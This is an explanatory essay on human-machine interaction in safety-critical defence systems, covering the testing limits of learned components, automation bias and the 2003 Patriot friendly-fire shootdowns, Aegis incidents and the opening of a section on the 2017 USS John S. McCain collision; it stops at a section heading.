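# Human-machine interaction in safety-critical defence systems: introducing new technology without eroding safety

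## What changes when a defence system learns and its operator becomes a supervisor

Human-machine interaction in defence concerns how people and equipment share a military task, including who watches, decides, acts and notices when something has gone wrong. It matters most in safety-critical systems, whose failure or misuse can kill or injure people or destroy valuable equipment. Examples are air-defence batteries, flight controls, ships' steering and software that proposes targets. The people at risk include a force's own crews, its allies and nearby civilians.

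For most of the twentieth century, the machine half of such a system did what engineers had built or written into it. Armed forces are now adding learned components, which are software whose behaviour comes from training on data or simulated experience rather than from rules written by engineers. A learned component may recognise vehicles in drone video, fly an aircraft, or suggest a course of action (a proposed plan for which forces do what, when and by what route). The operator (the person who uses, supervises or acts on the output of the system) then does less of the task by hand and more checking. These two changes compound each other, because more depends on the operator's checking when people can establish less about a component before it enters service.

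### How established equipment earns confidence

*System Safety* (Fairley, Pyster and Squires) defines safety in the most general sense as freedom from harm. No warship or missile battery can offer that, so engineers aim for a level of risk that someone with the authority to do so has accepted. The United States Department of Defense defines the relevant terms in its standard MIL-STD-882E, which Rodriguez (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, explained to a defence-industry conference. A hazard is a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, which is an unplanned event that causes death, injury or loss. Risk combines the severity of a mishap with its probability.

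The standard grades severity from negligible to catastrophic (a death, or a loss above $10 million, is catastrophic) and probability from improbable to frequent. A matrix turns each pair of grades into one of four risk levels, which determines who must accept the risk. If engineers judge a potentially fatal hazard "remote", it ranks as serious and goes to a programme executive office. If they judge it "improbable", it ranks as medium and the programme manager can accept it. The probability estimate can therefore change who has to accept the risk.

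For familiar equipment, that estimate rests on several kinds of evidence. Engineers write requirements and test against them. They know most of the ways a pump or an actuator fails, and service records show how fast parts wear. Some types of aircraft and ship have decades of operating history, and their crews have learned their quirks. Civil practice is similar. ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, calls for written software safety requirements, verification of individual software units, integration tests and control over later changes, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026). The standard also allows arguments that a part has already proved itself in use.

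Ordinary software already fits this picture less well than a pump does, because it does not wear out. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* points out that a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification, and that any flaw is there from the first day. The program fails at unpredictable moments only because its inputs are unpredictable. Confidence in ordinary code therefore depends heavily on the specification and on engineers' ability to read the program and check it against that specification.

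### What training on data takes away

A learned component has no complete specification to check it against. Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels are a tank, which is why the detector has to be trained. The training examples stand in for the specification, and nothing specifies what the component should do with inputs that fall between them, so its behaviour there is whatever training happened to produce. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023), a review of research on people working with AI, lists unpredictable behaviour and untraceable errors among the inherent technical risks of such systems.

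An Australian workshop of defence officials, industry and academics reached a related conclusion in June 2024. Assaad reported afterwards, in *Trustworthy Autonomy and AI in Safety-Critical Domains*, that safety has traditionally been a predictable and deterministic process with little room for uncertainty, and that AI unsettles it. Many learned components are deterministic in the narrow sense that the same input always yields the same output, but nobody can predict what output an unfamiliar input will produce.

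A system that learns can also fail without malfunctioning. When a detector overlooks a truck under camouflage netting, every part has worked as built, so an inspector has no damage to find, as there would be with a cracked pipe. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. Salako and Muhammad describe its companion standard, ISO 21448, which covers harm from functions that are insufficient but not broken.

Good results in one place may also fail to carry over to another. A system's operating envelope is the range of conditions for which there is evidence that it works safely, and for a learned component that range can be narrower than it looks. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a mild example, an autonomous car that stays in the same city while the season changes. Safe driving in autumn and winter does not automatically show that the car will be safe in spring and summer,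 because the mix of hazards differs. The paper's method lets an assessor reuse some of the old evidence if there are good reasons to believe that the new conditions are no worse. A car operator will often have such reasons, but a force entering a new theatre has fewer, because terrain, weather and equipment may all change at once and the opponent is trying to fool the sensors.

Developers can freeze a learned component so that it stops learning before it enters service, and later replace it with a retrained version. Each replacement is in effect a different piece of software under the same name. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) uses the term "negative flip" for an input that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Negative flips can accumulate even while average accuracy rises.

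Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, measured how often retrained models fail on cases that their predecessors got right. They trained simple models on 200 examples each to predict reoffending, hospital deaths and bad loans, then retrained them on 5,000. Every retrained model was better overall, but one that predicted hospital deaths failed on 60% of the cases its predecessor had got right. The lowest figure among the six pairs of models was 24%. Two hundred examples is a tiny training set and the first versions were weak, so a mature military model would probably fail on far fewer such cases, but somebody would still have to find them.

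Averages are a poor way to find what an update has changed. In the experiments of *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026), an edit to a model could look small and local on average while completely rewriting its behaviour on one subgroup of inputs. Hardware changes cause similar problems. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot whose owner replaces its gripper, after which restoring the old software does not restore the old behaviour. The American standard can already account for such changes because it ties the risk of testing or fielding a system to a specified configuration of hardware and software, and a retrained model is a new configuration.

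*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI models that predict how an environment will respond to actions, warns that successful adaptation is not evidence that a system is still safe. For each update, a safety authority should ask for the safeguards the survey recommends: rerunning a frozen set of old test scenarios, releasing the change gradually and keeping a previous version to go back to. The survey found little direct evidence for automatic re-certification of systems that update continuously.

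*Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) describes a method that could considerably reduce the work of checking each new version of a system. The method computes a region of the model's internal settings within which performance on earlier tasks provably holds, then adjusts any proposed update to stay inside that region. The guarantee covers only the tasks included in the computation, so it does not establish how the updated system will perform in unfamiliar conditions.

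### How much a clean test record proves

With the specification incomplete, more of the case for safety has to rest on testing, but even a run of tests without failures supports only a limited claim. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that gives such a run at least a 5% chance satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n because ln 20 ≈ 3. After n trials without a failure, a tester can therefore state with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For other confidence levels the bound is ln(1/δ)/n, where δ is the accepted chance of being wrong; *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses it in this form. Statisticians call the 95% version the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to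 Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

The figures for 20 and 50 trials below come from *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots. The other figures use the same formula and assume ten trials a day.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time at ten trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9%, about 1 in 7 | 2 days |
| 50 | 5.8%, about 1 in 17 | 5 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 | 10 months |
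| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 | 82 years |

A system that fails one time in eight could therefore still complete twenty demonstrations without a failure. A single failure during the long series raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs about 474,000 trials instead of 300,000. If the developers fix the fault by retraining, they have a new component, and strictly speaking the tester must start the count again.

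Aviation can require much higher reliability than one failure in 100,000. Butler and Finelli set a target failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. A single unit that just met the target would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing, and 10,000 units running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure. They also examined a popular shortcut, which extrapolates reliability from the rate at which testers find and remove bugs. For the six programs they studied, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. They concluded that statistical testing cannot establish reliability of this order.

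Their paper dealt with hand-written software, so the problem is older than machine learning. The newer difficulty is that learned components have little evidence of safety beyond their test results. Engineers can compensate for some of the missing evidence by design, for instance with run-time assurance, in which a simpler, trusted monitor takes over from a learned component before the component crosses a defined safety limit.

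Systems that receive inputs infrequently need less testing time. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program that receives one input a day, and that testers can run in a tenth of a second per input, would need only 1.32 years of testing to meet the same target. A planning aid that produces a few plans a day has a similarly low input rate, but each test would take much longer because somebody must judge whether the battle plan was right.

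All these figures assume independent trials under the conditions of real use, with every failure noticed, and each assumption is doubtful in practice. Successive decisions by the same classifier are connected, and Salako and Muhammad call independence approximate "at best". A hundred detections of one truck in consecutive video frames are closer to one trial than to a hundred. Failures can also go unnoticed. If an automatic monitor brakes a car and nothing happens, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise to judge whether braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad's main result is that logs that record a failure, but not whether it was a false alarm or a miss, can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. In air defence, a false alarm can lead to friendly fire, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces, and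 a miss can let a missile through.

### From operator to supervisor

Because testing leaves doubt, armed forces usually give a person the means to prevent the system from causing harm. A person in the loop must authorise the system before it acts, while a person on the loop supervises a system that acts by itself unless stopped. The Patriot air-defence system has a mode of each kind. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes how the person in either role uses an interface of screens and controls to monitor the system and, if necessary, deactivate or override it. For someone controlling an uncrewed vehicle from far away, the interface is the only sensory contact with the machine.

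Puscas distinguishes automation, which is predictable, from autonomy, which is less so, and observes that nearly all the available research concerns automation. That research still applies to autonomous systems, because operators cannot always tell the two apart and may face much the same problems with both.

The classic account of those problems is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which drew on chemical plants, power stations and flight decks. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator is left mostly with abnormal or ambiguous situations, and has less practice than before in handling them.

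Part of the difficulty is that physical skills fade without use, so a former expert who has only been monitoring may have become a novice again. Yet operators have to take over when something is already wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. They also lose track of what the system is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran a plant by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to learn how the process was behaving. A supervisor who has seconds to respond must act on very little information. Bainbridge also passes on a worry that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them manually, and that a later generation would never acquire those skills.

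Supervisors also have trouble staying attentive. Vigilance studies have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can replace this constant watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails, and people stop checking equipment that has worked well for a long time. Making operators keep a written log does not help much, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

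Bainbridge argued that if a computer makes decisions because human judgement is not good enough for the task, a human cannot be expected to decide which of them to accept. She thought a person could at most judge whether a decision looked acceptable overall, without following how the computer had reached it. The computers she described followed rules that an engineer could work through later, without time pressure, but a learned component may have no rules that can be checked this way.

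Bainbridge proposed several remedies. Operators could take manual control for a short time each shift or practise on simulators. She argued that where failures develop within seconds, the response has to be automatic, and that if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Machines should fail obviously, because gradual degradation hides the fault. Her final irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs an operator to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

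Bainbridge's paper argues from earlier studies, without an experiment of its own, and predicts the direction of effects but not their size. It does not argue that automation makes things worse. In one simulator study Bainbridge cites, people controlled a single simple process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complicated cockpit setting. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) has since extended her reasoning to training, procedures and design. It argues that these remedies often treat human variability as a fault to suppress, although few of them would work without people who adapt when the plan does not fit.

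A supervisor can trust a machine too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. The opposite, which Assaad calls under-trust, leads people to ignore a system that would have helped them. The aim is calibrated trust, which means relying on a machine to the degree that it is reliable in the current situation. The situation matters because a supervisor who knows that a detector is right 95% of the time still does not know whether to believe it about a particular vehicle at dusk in the rain.

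### Why a better machine can make a worse team

In a simple illustrative model with invented numbers, the machine makes errors at some rate and a person catches a share of them. The rate of errors that reach the outside world is then the machine's error rate times the share the person misses.

Older machine: wrong 5% of the time, person catches 80% of its errors: 5% × 0.20 = 1.0%

Better machine: wrong 2% of the time, person catches 20% of its errors: 2% × 0.80 = 1.6%

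Although the new machine makes fewer than half as many errors as the old one, the person and machine together make 60% more. To match the old combined error rate, the person would still have to catch half of the new machine's errors. The model leaves out the harm that an overly distrustful supervisor can do by overruling the machine when it is right. If that happened in 1% of the correct cases, it would add about one percentage point to the combined error rate with either machine, roughly doubling the rate with the old one.

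Bainbridge gives one reason to expect such a drop in the catch rate, which is that when errors are rare, people get little practice at catching them and their attention wanders. Bansal and colleagues tested another possible reason, that an update may move the errors to places where the user has learned not to look. They hired online workers to play a game in which an AI partner judged whether objects were defective. Workers could accept the verdict or give up some earnings to be sure of the right answer. The partner was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a pattern that a player could learn, such as failing on all blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised its accuracy to 85%. The teams' scores rose when the update added no new kinds of error, but fell below the score for no update when it did.

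The experiment was a game with coloured shapes and small stakes in which workers could buy the correct answer, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to what would happen in a command post. The workers also recovered once they had learned the new pattern, which suggests that some of the damage is temporary and that retraining users along with the model would reduce it. But under controlled conditions, team performance fell after the model became more accurate, and testing the model alone would not have revealed this.

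The model depends on the share of machine errors that people catch, but few studies measure anything like it. Bach and colleagues found that research in safety-critical industries relies most on users' reports of their own perceptions, attitudes and trust. These reports don't measure whether people catch errors, because a crew can report high trust in a system whether or not they would notice its mistakes.

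Between 2003 and 2026 armed forces met these problems in accidents, flight trials, experiments and war, and the same questions apply to every case. Was the machine new, or its controls, or only the way people used it? How did the operators' work change, and did anyone prepare them for it? When something went wrong, what protected safety, or should have but did not? How good is the evidence? An accident board with access to the recordings, an experiment with volunteers and a ministry describing its own programme do not deserve the same weight.

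## The Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003: an automatic mode without a new way of working

In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet, killing three airmen. Patriot combines a radar, a control station and missile launchers to defend an area against aircraft and ballistic missiles. It had no machine-learned components, and its automatic mode had been part of the system since the Army first fielded it in 1984. The Army had changed how it used that mode but had done little to prepare the people who supervised it.

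Much of the public evidence on the human side comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and helped investigate the shootdowns. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) calls his account "a mostly personal story". He had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992 and so had a stake in the diagnosis, but official British and American reports support much of it.

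### A mode borrowed from nuclear missile defence

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the computer detects and classifies objects, but the operator is in the loop and makes each decision to fire. In automatic mode, the system fires at anything it has classified as a threat, and the operator is only on the loop, supervising. In either mode, the crew can still abort a missile in flight.

Hawley saw the semi-automatic mode as a small step beyond the older Hawk system. The automatic mode was so different that he asked an engineer at the main contractor where its logic had come from. The engineer told him it came from Safeguard, the first operational American system for shooting down ballistic missiles, which was deployed briefly in the 1970s to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once someone authorised Safeguard to start, the computer mostly ran the battle by itself.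 Hawley thinks this design was reasonable for that job, because commanders in a nuclear war will tolerate a very high risk of error.

Patriot works at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace where a fast object descending towards the battery may be a missile or a friendly aircraft returning to base. Hawley calls the borrowed logic "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The automatic mode was also close to all-or-nothing because it had few "decision leverage points", Hawley's term for places in the engagement sequence where an operator can influence what the system does next.

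Some officers wanted automatic mode to be the preferred way to fight, but studies that Hawley worked on before 1984 found it unsuitable against aircraft, and in its first guidance the Army told units not to use it. The mode stayed in the system because it was available and because some Cold War situations might have called for it.

The Army changed its mind about automatic engagement because of ballistic missiles. From 1988, upgrades gave Patriot a limited ability to intercept short-range ballistic missiles, which involves engagements too fast and complex for a person to run by hand. Crews therefore switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. Analysts still dispute how many Scuds they hit, but the Army was convinced that automatic mode worked. Hawley, who had heard anecdotes about near misses with friendly aircraft, wrote a paper in 1992 applying existing research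 on automation to air defence, but it led to no change. The Army then reduced operator training and the experience level of crews. By 2002 its official guidance named automatic engagement as the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

### The Tornado

The Patriot batteries in the 2003 war were assigned to shoot down ballistic missiles, not aircraft. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions.

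At 02:48 local time on 23 March (still 22 March in London), a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending through about 18,000 feet towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. It received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, as the rules of engagement allowed, and the missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

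The RAF's board of inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses, so this shootdown is much better documented than the second. The board listed eight contributory factors, including the criteria Patriot's computer used to identify anti-radiation missiles. These criteria covered the many types available worldwide and were so broad that a Tornado starting its descent met them. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

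The Tornado's transponder had also failed, most likely because of a power fault that the cockpit did not display. Ground crew had checked it before engine start, but no firm evidence shows that it answered a single query during the whole mission. Coalition aircraft used a second, unencrypted IFF code as well, which the battery could not check because it did not have the codes loaded. The board suspected that poor communications were partly to blame. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had no wide picture of the traffic around them. (The British report calls this "autonomous" operation, by which it means a battery working alone.)

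The last important factor was training. The Army had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crew had practised recognising generic threats, but their training had not focused on false alarms or on the threats specific to Iraq. The board concluded that if the crew had held their fire, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the system to reclassify it.

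Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, reports that this battery was in semi-automatic mode, so a person had to approve the shot and did. That complicates Hawley's account, which focuses mostly on the automatic mode. Patriot can classify tracks automatically while leaving the decision to fire with the crew, and here the automated classification was enough to cause the accident. The crew had a minute to decide, had no air picture and had been trained to trust the classification, so they had little basis for refusing. Hawley's history of the automatic mode fits this case less well than his argument that an automated system is in effect fully automated when its crew is inadequately trained.

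US Central Command reached a narrower conclusion than the British board. It attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found that the crew had followed existing procedures (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

### The Hornet

Two days after the Tornado's loss, a US F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar, believing it had targeted the aircraft. The strike damaged the radar but hurt nobody. Navy pilots were also worried about Patriots. Lieutenant Nathan White, who flew an F/A-18, named avoiding them among his top concerns in his last e-mail home, according to UPI (2003).

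By then Patriot units had improvised a safeguard. Commanders apparently wanted a second look before any missile left, so they kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, which prevented them from firing until someone returned them to "ready". Hawley explains that this was flawed because the launchers' status was the only remaining barrier to firing. A Patriot battery needs both an authorised engagement and a launcher that is able to shoot, and in automatic mode the computer authorises the engagement itself as soon as it classifies a track as a threat. An order to bring the launchers to "ready" was therefore an order to fire on any track the computer had classified as a threat, although it sounded like a preparatory step.

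On 2 April two F/A-18s were flying south past Karbala, in central Iraq, returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Patriot batteries had moved up to protect the advancing ground forces, partly against an expected chemical attack. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), which summarises Central Command's findings, one battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the air defence command centre, which designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also reported a missile and concluded that it was itself the target, and the matching reports made everyone more confident that the track was a missile.

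The tactical director, who controlled the batteries from the command centre, then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says that the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement, and either did not know or forgot under pressure that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. The system almost immediately fired two missiles, and White was killed.

Accounts differ on what the radars detected. According to Hawley (2017), the reported track came from electromagnetic interference between radars, and there was no real object behind it. In his account, the interceptor flew to where the ballistic missile should have been, switched on its own seeker, found nothing there and locked on to the Hornet nearby. CNA (2018), a research centre that works for the US Navy, says instead that Patriot misclassified the Hornet itself as a ballistic missile. Central Command's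 summary and *Not by widgets alone*, Hawley's own 2011 article in the Armed Forces Journal, give the same explanation as CNA. Scharre, who relied on correspondence with Hawley for the seeker explanation, presents it only as a possibility and says that why the missile struck the jet is still unknown.

Theodore Postol, a weapons expert at MIT, suggested a mechanism that might partly reconcile the two versions, though he calls it a guess. *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* describes how two similar radars tracking the same target can create a "ghost" missile track. If this happened, the Hornet would have caused the false track without being the object the crew thought they saw.

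The difference affects how much the crew could have done. CNA reports that an E-3 early-warning aircraft had tracked both jets and reported them as friendly, while Patriot classified them as unknown and did not match its tracks to the E-3's. If the dangerous track was the Hornet, information that could have saved White was available. But CNA says the operator had not been monitoring it and did not examine the track before giving the order. If the track was a ghost, a correct label on the Hornet would not have removed the ghost, though a closer look might have raised doubts about a missile that no one else could see.

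### Rare threats and frequent false alarms

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight engagements were confirmed successes and one was a probable success, and none of the missiles did any damage. Any remedy had to preserve this performance, which ruled out switching the automation off.

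Sources count the engagements differently. Hawley counts 11 by US units, nine against missiles and two (18%) against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board counts three friendly-fire incidents because it includes the F-16's attack on the Patriot radar. According to a CBS "60 Minutes" report quoted in *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), Patriot attacked friendly targets in three of 12 uses, a figure that probably also includes the F-16 incident. All these sources either report three deaths or are consistent with that number.

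During the same 30 days coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile that Patriot engaged. That ratio strongly affects how far a crew should believe an alarm. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1 track in 1,000 is a hostile missile and that the classifier is right 99% of the time, for missiles and friendly aircraft alike. Out of 100,000 tracks it would produce these results:

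| Illustrative example | Classified as missile | Classified as friendly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile missiles | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Friendly aircraft | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All tracks | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are true, or about 9%. An operator who believes every alarm because the classifier is 99% accurate will be wrong about ten times out of eleven. With one missile per 4,000 friendly aircraft, only about 2.4% of alarms are true. In a heavy attack in which half of all tracks are missiles, the same classifier's alarms are true 99% of the time. The Army had designed its procedures for that kind of war, in which trusting the system would have been good advice. The Defense Science Board made essentially this criticism when it called Patriot's largely automatic protocol a poor match for the conditions in Iraq.

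The invented 1% error rate is much too high for Patriot's actual decisions to fire. If each sortie had produced one track, it would have meant about 400 false alarms, whereas crews shot at two aircraft. But many sorties never came near a battery, others must have produced many tracks, and no public source gives the number of false alarms that crews saw and rejected. Crews certainly saw some, as Robert Riggs, a television reporter embedded with a battery, told "60 Minutes" that operators saw spurious missiles, some of which were friendly aircraft and others nothing at all.

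A second check makes alarms much more reliable if its errors are independent of the first check's. Suppose another sensor with the same 99% accuracy re-examines the 1,098 alarms. It will confirm 98 of the 99 real missiles but only about 10 of the 999 friendly aircraft, so an alarm that passes both checks is true about 91% of the time. IFF should have been such a check. The Defense Science Board found that IFF's encrypted mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and said it was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. On 2 April the second battery's report seemed to offer independent confirmation, but it added almost no evidence if the same interference had misled both radars.

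### The tactical director or the training

An Army board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director. According to Hawley, the board held that there was enough evidence after launch to show that the engagement was a mistake, and that the director should have terminated it. This view has some support. CNA also identifies errors of human judgement, and *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an unofficial copy of an NBC News story, quotes Central Command's finding that the command centre violated proper procedures for bringing the battery to launch status.

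Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted and an obvious case of hindsight bias. The short time available to abort supports his view. White's father, relying on what Navy officials had told him, said the missiles destroyed the jet less than ten seconds after White saw them launch. In roughly that time, someone who had not intended to fire would have had to notice the launch, work out why it had happened, find evidence that the target was false and send an abort command. Central Command eventually decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

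As well as faulting one officer, the board criticised Patriot training for emphasising rote drills over critical thinking, and the system's developers and users for what it called blind faith in technology. Hawley and the board therefore agreed on much of the background, but disagreed about whether someone the Army had trained this way could fairly be expected to have done better.

The Army Research Laboratory's 2004 assessment began with a question from Major General Michael Vane, the chief of air defence artillery, about how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team traced the shootdowns to two causes. The first was "undisciplined automation", which Bainbridge had warned about, in which operators are left to monitor whatever designers have managed to automate. The second was automation bias among the crews, which the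 team blamed mostly on years of decisions by developers, trainers and commanders. An accident inquiry can show that a crew followed a wrong classification, but measuring how often crews do so takes controlled experiments.

*Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air-defence systems by Bode and Watts (2021), describes a similar shift from active control to passive supervision. According to the study, operators have meaningful control only if they understand how the system makes decisions, understand the situation around them, and can scrutinise what the system proposes. The crew that shot down the Tornado had no air picture, so they could not properly understand the situation. The tactical director in the second case did not understand how the system made decisions, at least at the critical moment, having missed what "ready" would do.

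Hawley therefore recommends giving operators points in the sequence where they can influence an engagement. The Army added one with Weapon Safe, a setting that requires crews to consent explicitly to each engagement. It has the same protective effect as keeping launchers on standby, but avoids the ambiguous "ready" order. Hawley would keep the automatic mode, because a crew that intervenes too much could be overwhelmed in a mass ballistic missile attack.

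Crews also need expertise, by which Hawley means the ability to reason about situations that no drill has covered. He recommends realistic training built around difficult cases, so that operators learn when to trust the system and when to check it more closely. The laboratory tested such a course with soldiers from an operational unit and reported good results, but the Army mostly bought the extra training equipment and did not restructure the teaching. It also kept moving people to new posts before they could become proficient, although research suggests that even competence takes several years of full-time work. New courses did include incidents like those of 2003 and taught crews how to question a classification, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script.

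Hawley's final recommendation is that expert operators try out prototypes early in development. The Army usually fixes detailed requirements at the start and leaves most testing until the design is almost impossible to change. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding also attributes military accidents to the way armed forces develop software, and his argument is relevant to the 2017 collision of USS John S. McCain.

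These recommendations are plausible, but the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence for the diagnosis. No one compared the combat performance of otherwise similar units with and without the better training, and the full Defense Science Board report is classified. Scharre, using the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", is also less hopeful about prevention. He argues that in a complex system whose parts interact quickly, some failures are inevitable given enough use. On this view, the people around Patriot mattered most after the first mistakes, because they could stop the system before it repeated them.

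After the second shootdown the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The batteries did not fire again during the campaign, but Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. Safety therefore depended partly on Iraq not firing any more of them.

According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the Army's later manual requires crews to engage aircraft manually but allows either mode for ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, which crews typically engage automatically. The manual-only rule reduces the risk to aircraft that the system classifies correctly. It would not by itself have protected the Tornado, which the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile, or the Hornet, on either account of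 its shootdown.

### How the Navy uses a similar machine

In their CSET paper, Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis, the air-defence system on many US Navy warships. The two offer almost the same range of automation. Each can leave identification to people, identify tracks itself and recommend targets, or fire on its own while a person retains the power to stop it. The Army operated Patriot at the automatic end of that range by default. The Navy has several qualified officers and sailors work on identifying a track, and they can do this by hand even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. The Navy also stresses in its training material that equipment can fail. Kahn and colleagues describe the result as a bias towards the system in the Army and towards the human in the Navy.

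The comparison shows that technology does not by itself determine the way of working. It is weaker evidence that the Navy's way is safer. Kahn and colleagues base part of the comparison on a 1991 Navy training manual, which warns that IFF may malfunction. But the manual also says that if time is short and no correct reply arrives, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". That rule would also have endangered a Tornado with a failed transponder.

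In July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. In the CSET account, Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending and took it for an Iranian fighter. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, had been warned of an attack that weekend, and knew that an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, the year before. Unlike the Patriot crews, who believed incorrect information from their system, the Vincennes crew failed to take in correct information. More deference to the system would have saved the airliner. This is a serious problem for any remedy that only gives people more control, and it is why Hawley's demand for expertise seems more important than the choice of mode.

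On 22 December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired at friendly aircraft in the Red Sea and shot down an F/A-18 Super Hornet from the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The crew had mistaken the jet for a missile launched by Yemen's Houthi forces, and both aviators ejected safely, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the Navy blamed a lack of integrated training between the cruiser and the rest of the carrier's strike group, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" aboard, meaning people did not challenge a colleague's mistake firmly enough.

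Gettysburg had rejoined operations in the Red Sea only three days earlier and had taken no part in planning the strikes from which the group's aircraft were returning. Defense-Aerospace also reports that during the engagement, people in the control room either ignored calls to cease fire or did not hear them. The Navy assigns several qualified people to each identification, but this protects an aircraft only if they know what friendly traffic to expect and someone who sees the error can get the others to stop.

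## The USS John S. McCain collision of 2017: new controls for a familiar task

Having many people on watch did not protect the destroyer USS John S. McCain either. As it approached Singapore before dawn on 21 August 2017, none of the 14 people on its bridge realised for more than two minutes which console was steering the ship. It turned across the path of a tanker, the Alnic MC, and ten sailors died in the collision.

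Steering is one of the oldest jobs in any navy, and no system on the McCain's bridge used machine learning. Only the controls were new. Technicians had replaced the traditional ones a year before the collision with the Integrated Bridge and Navigation System (IBNS), a touchscreen system built by Northrop Grumman. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the accident for the news organisation ProPublica, trace IBNS to a Navy effort in the early 2000s to run ships with fewer people. A dozen or more sailors could be on a destroyer's bridge, and the new system was meant to let as few as three navigate.

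Investigators had the ship's electronic logs, so the sequence of events is well established. It is less clear from the logs who operated which controls, and why.

### How the crew lost track of the steering

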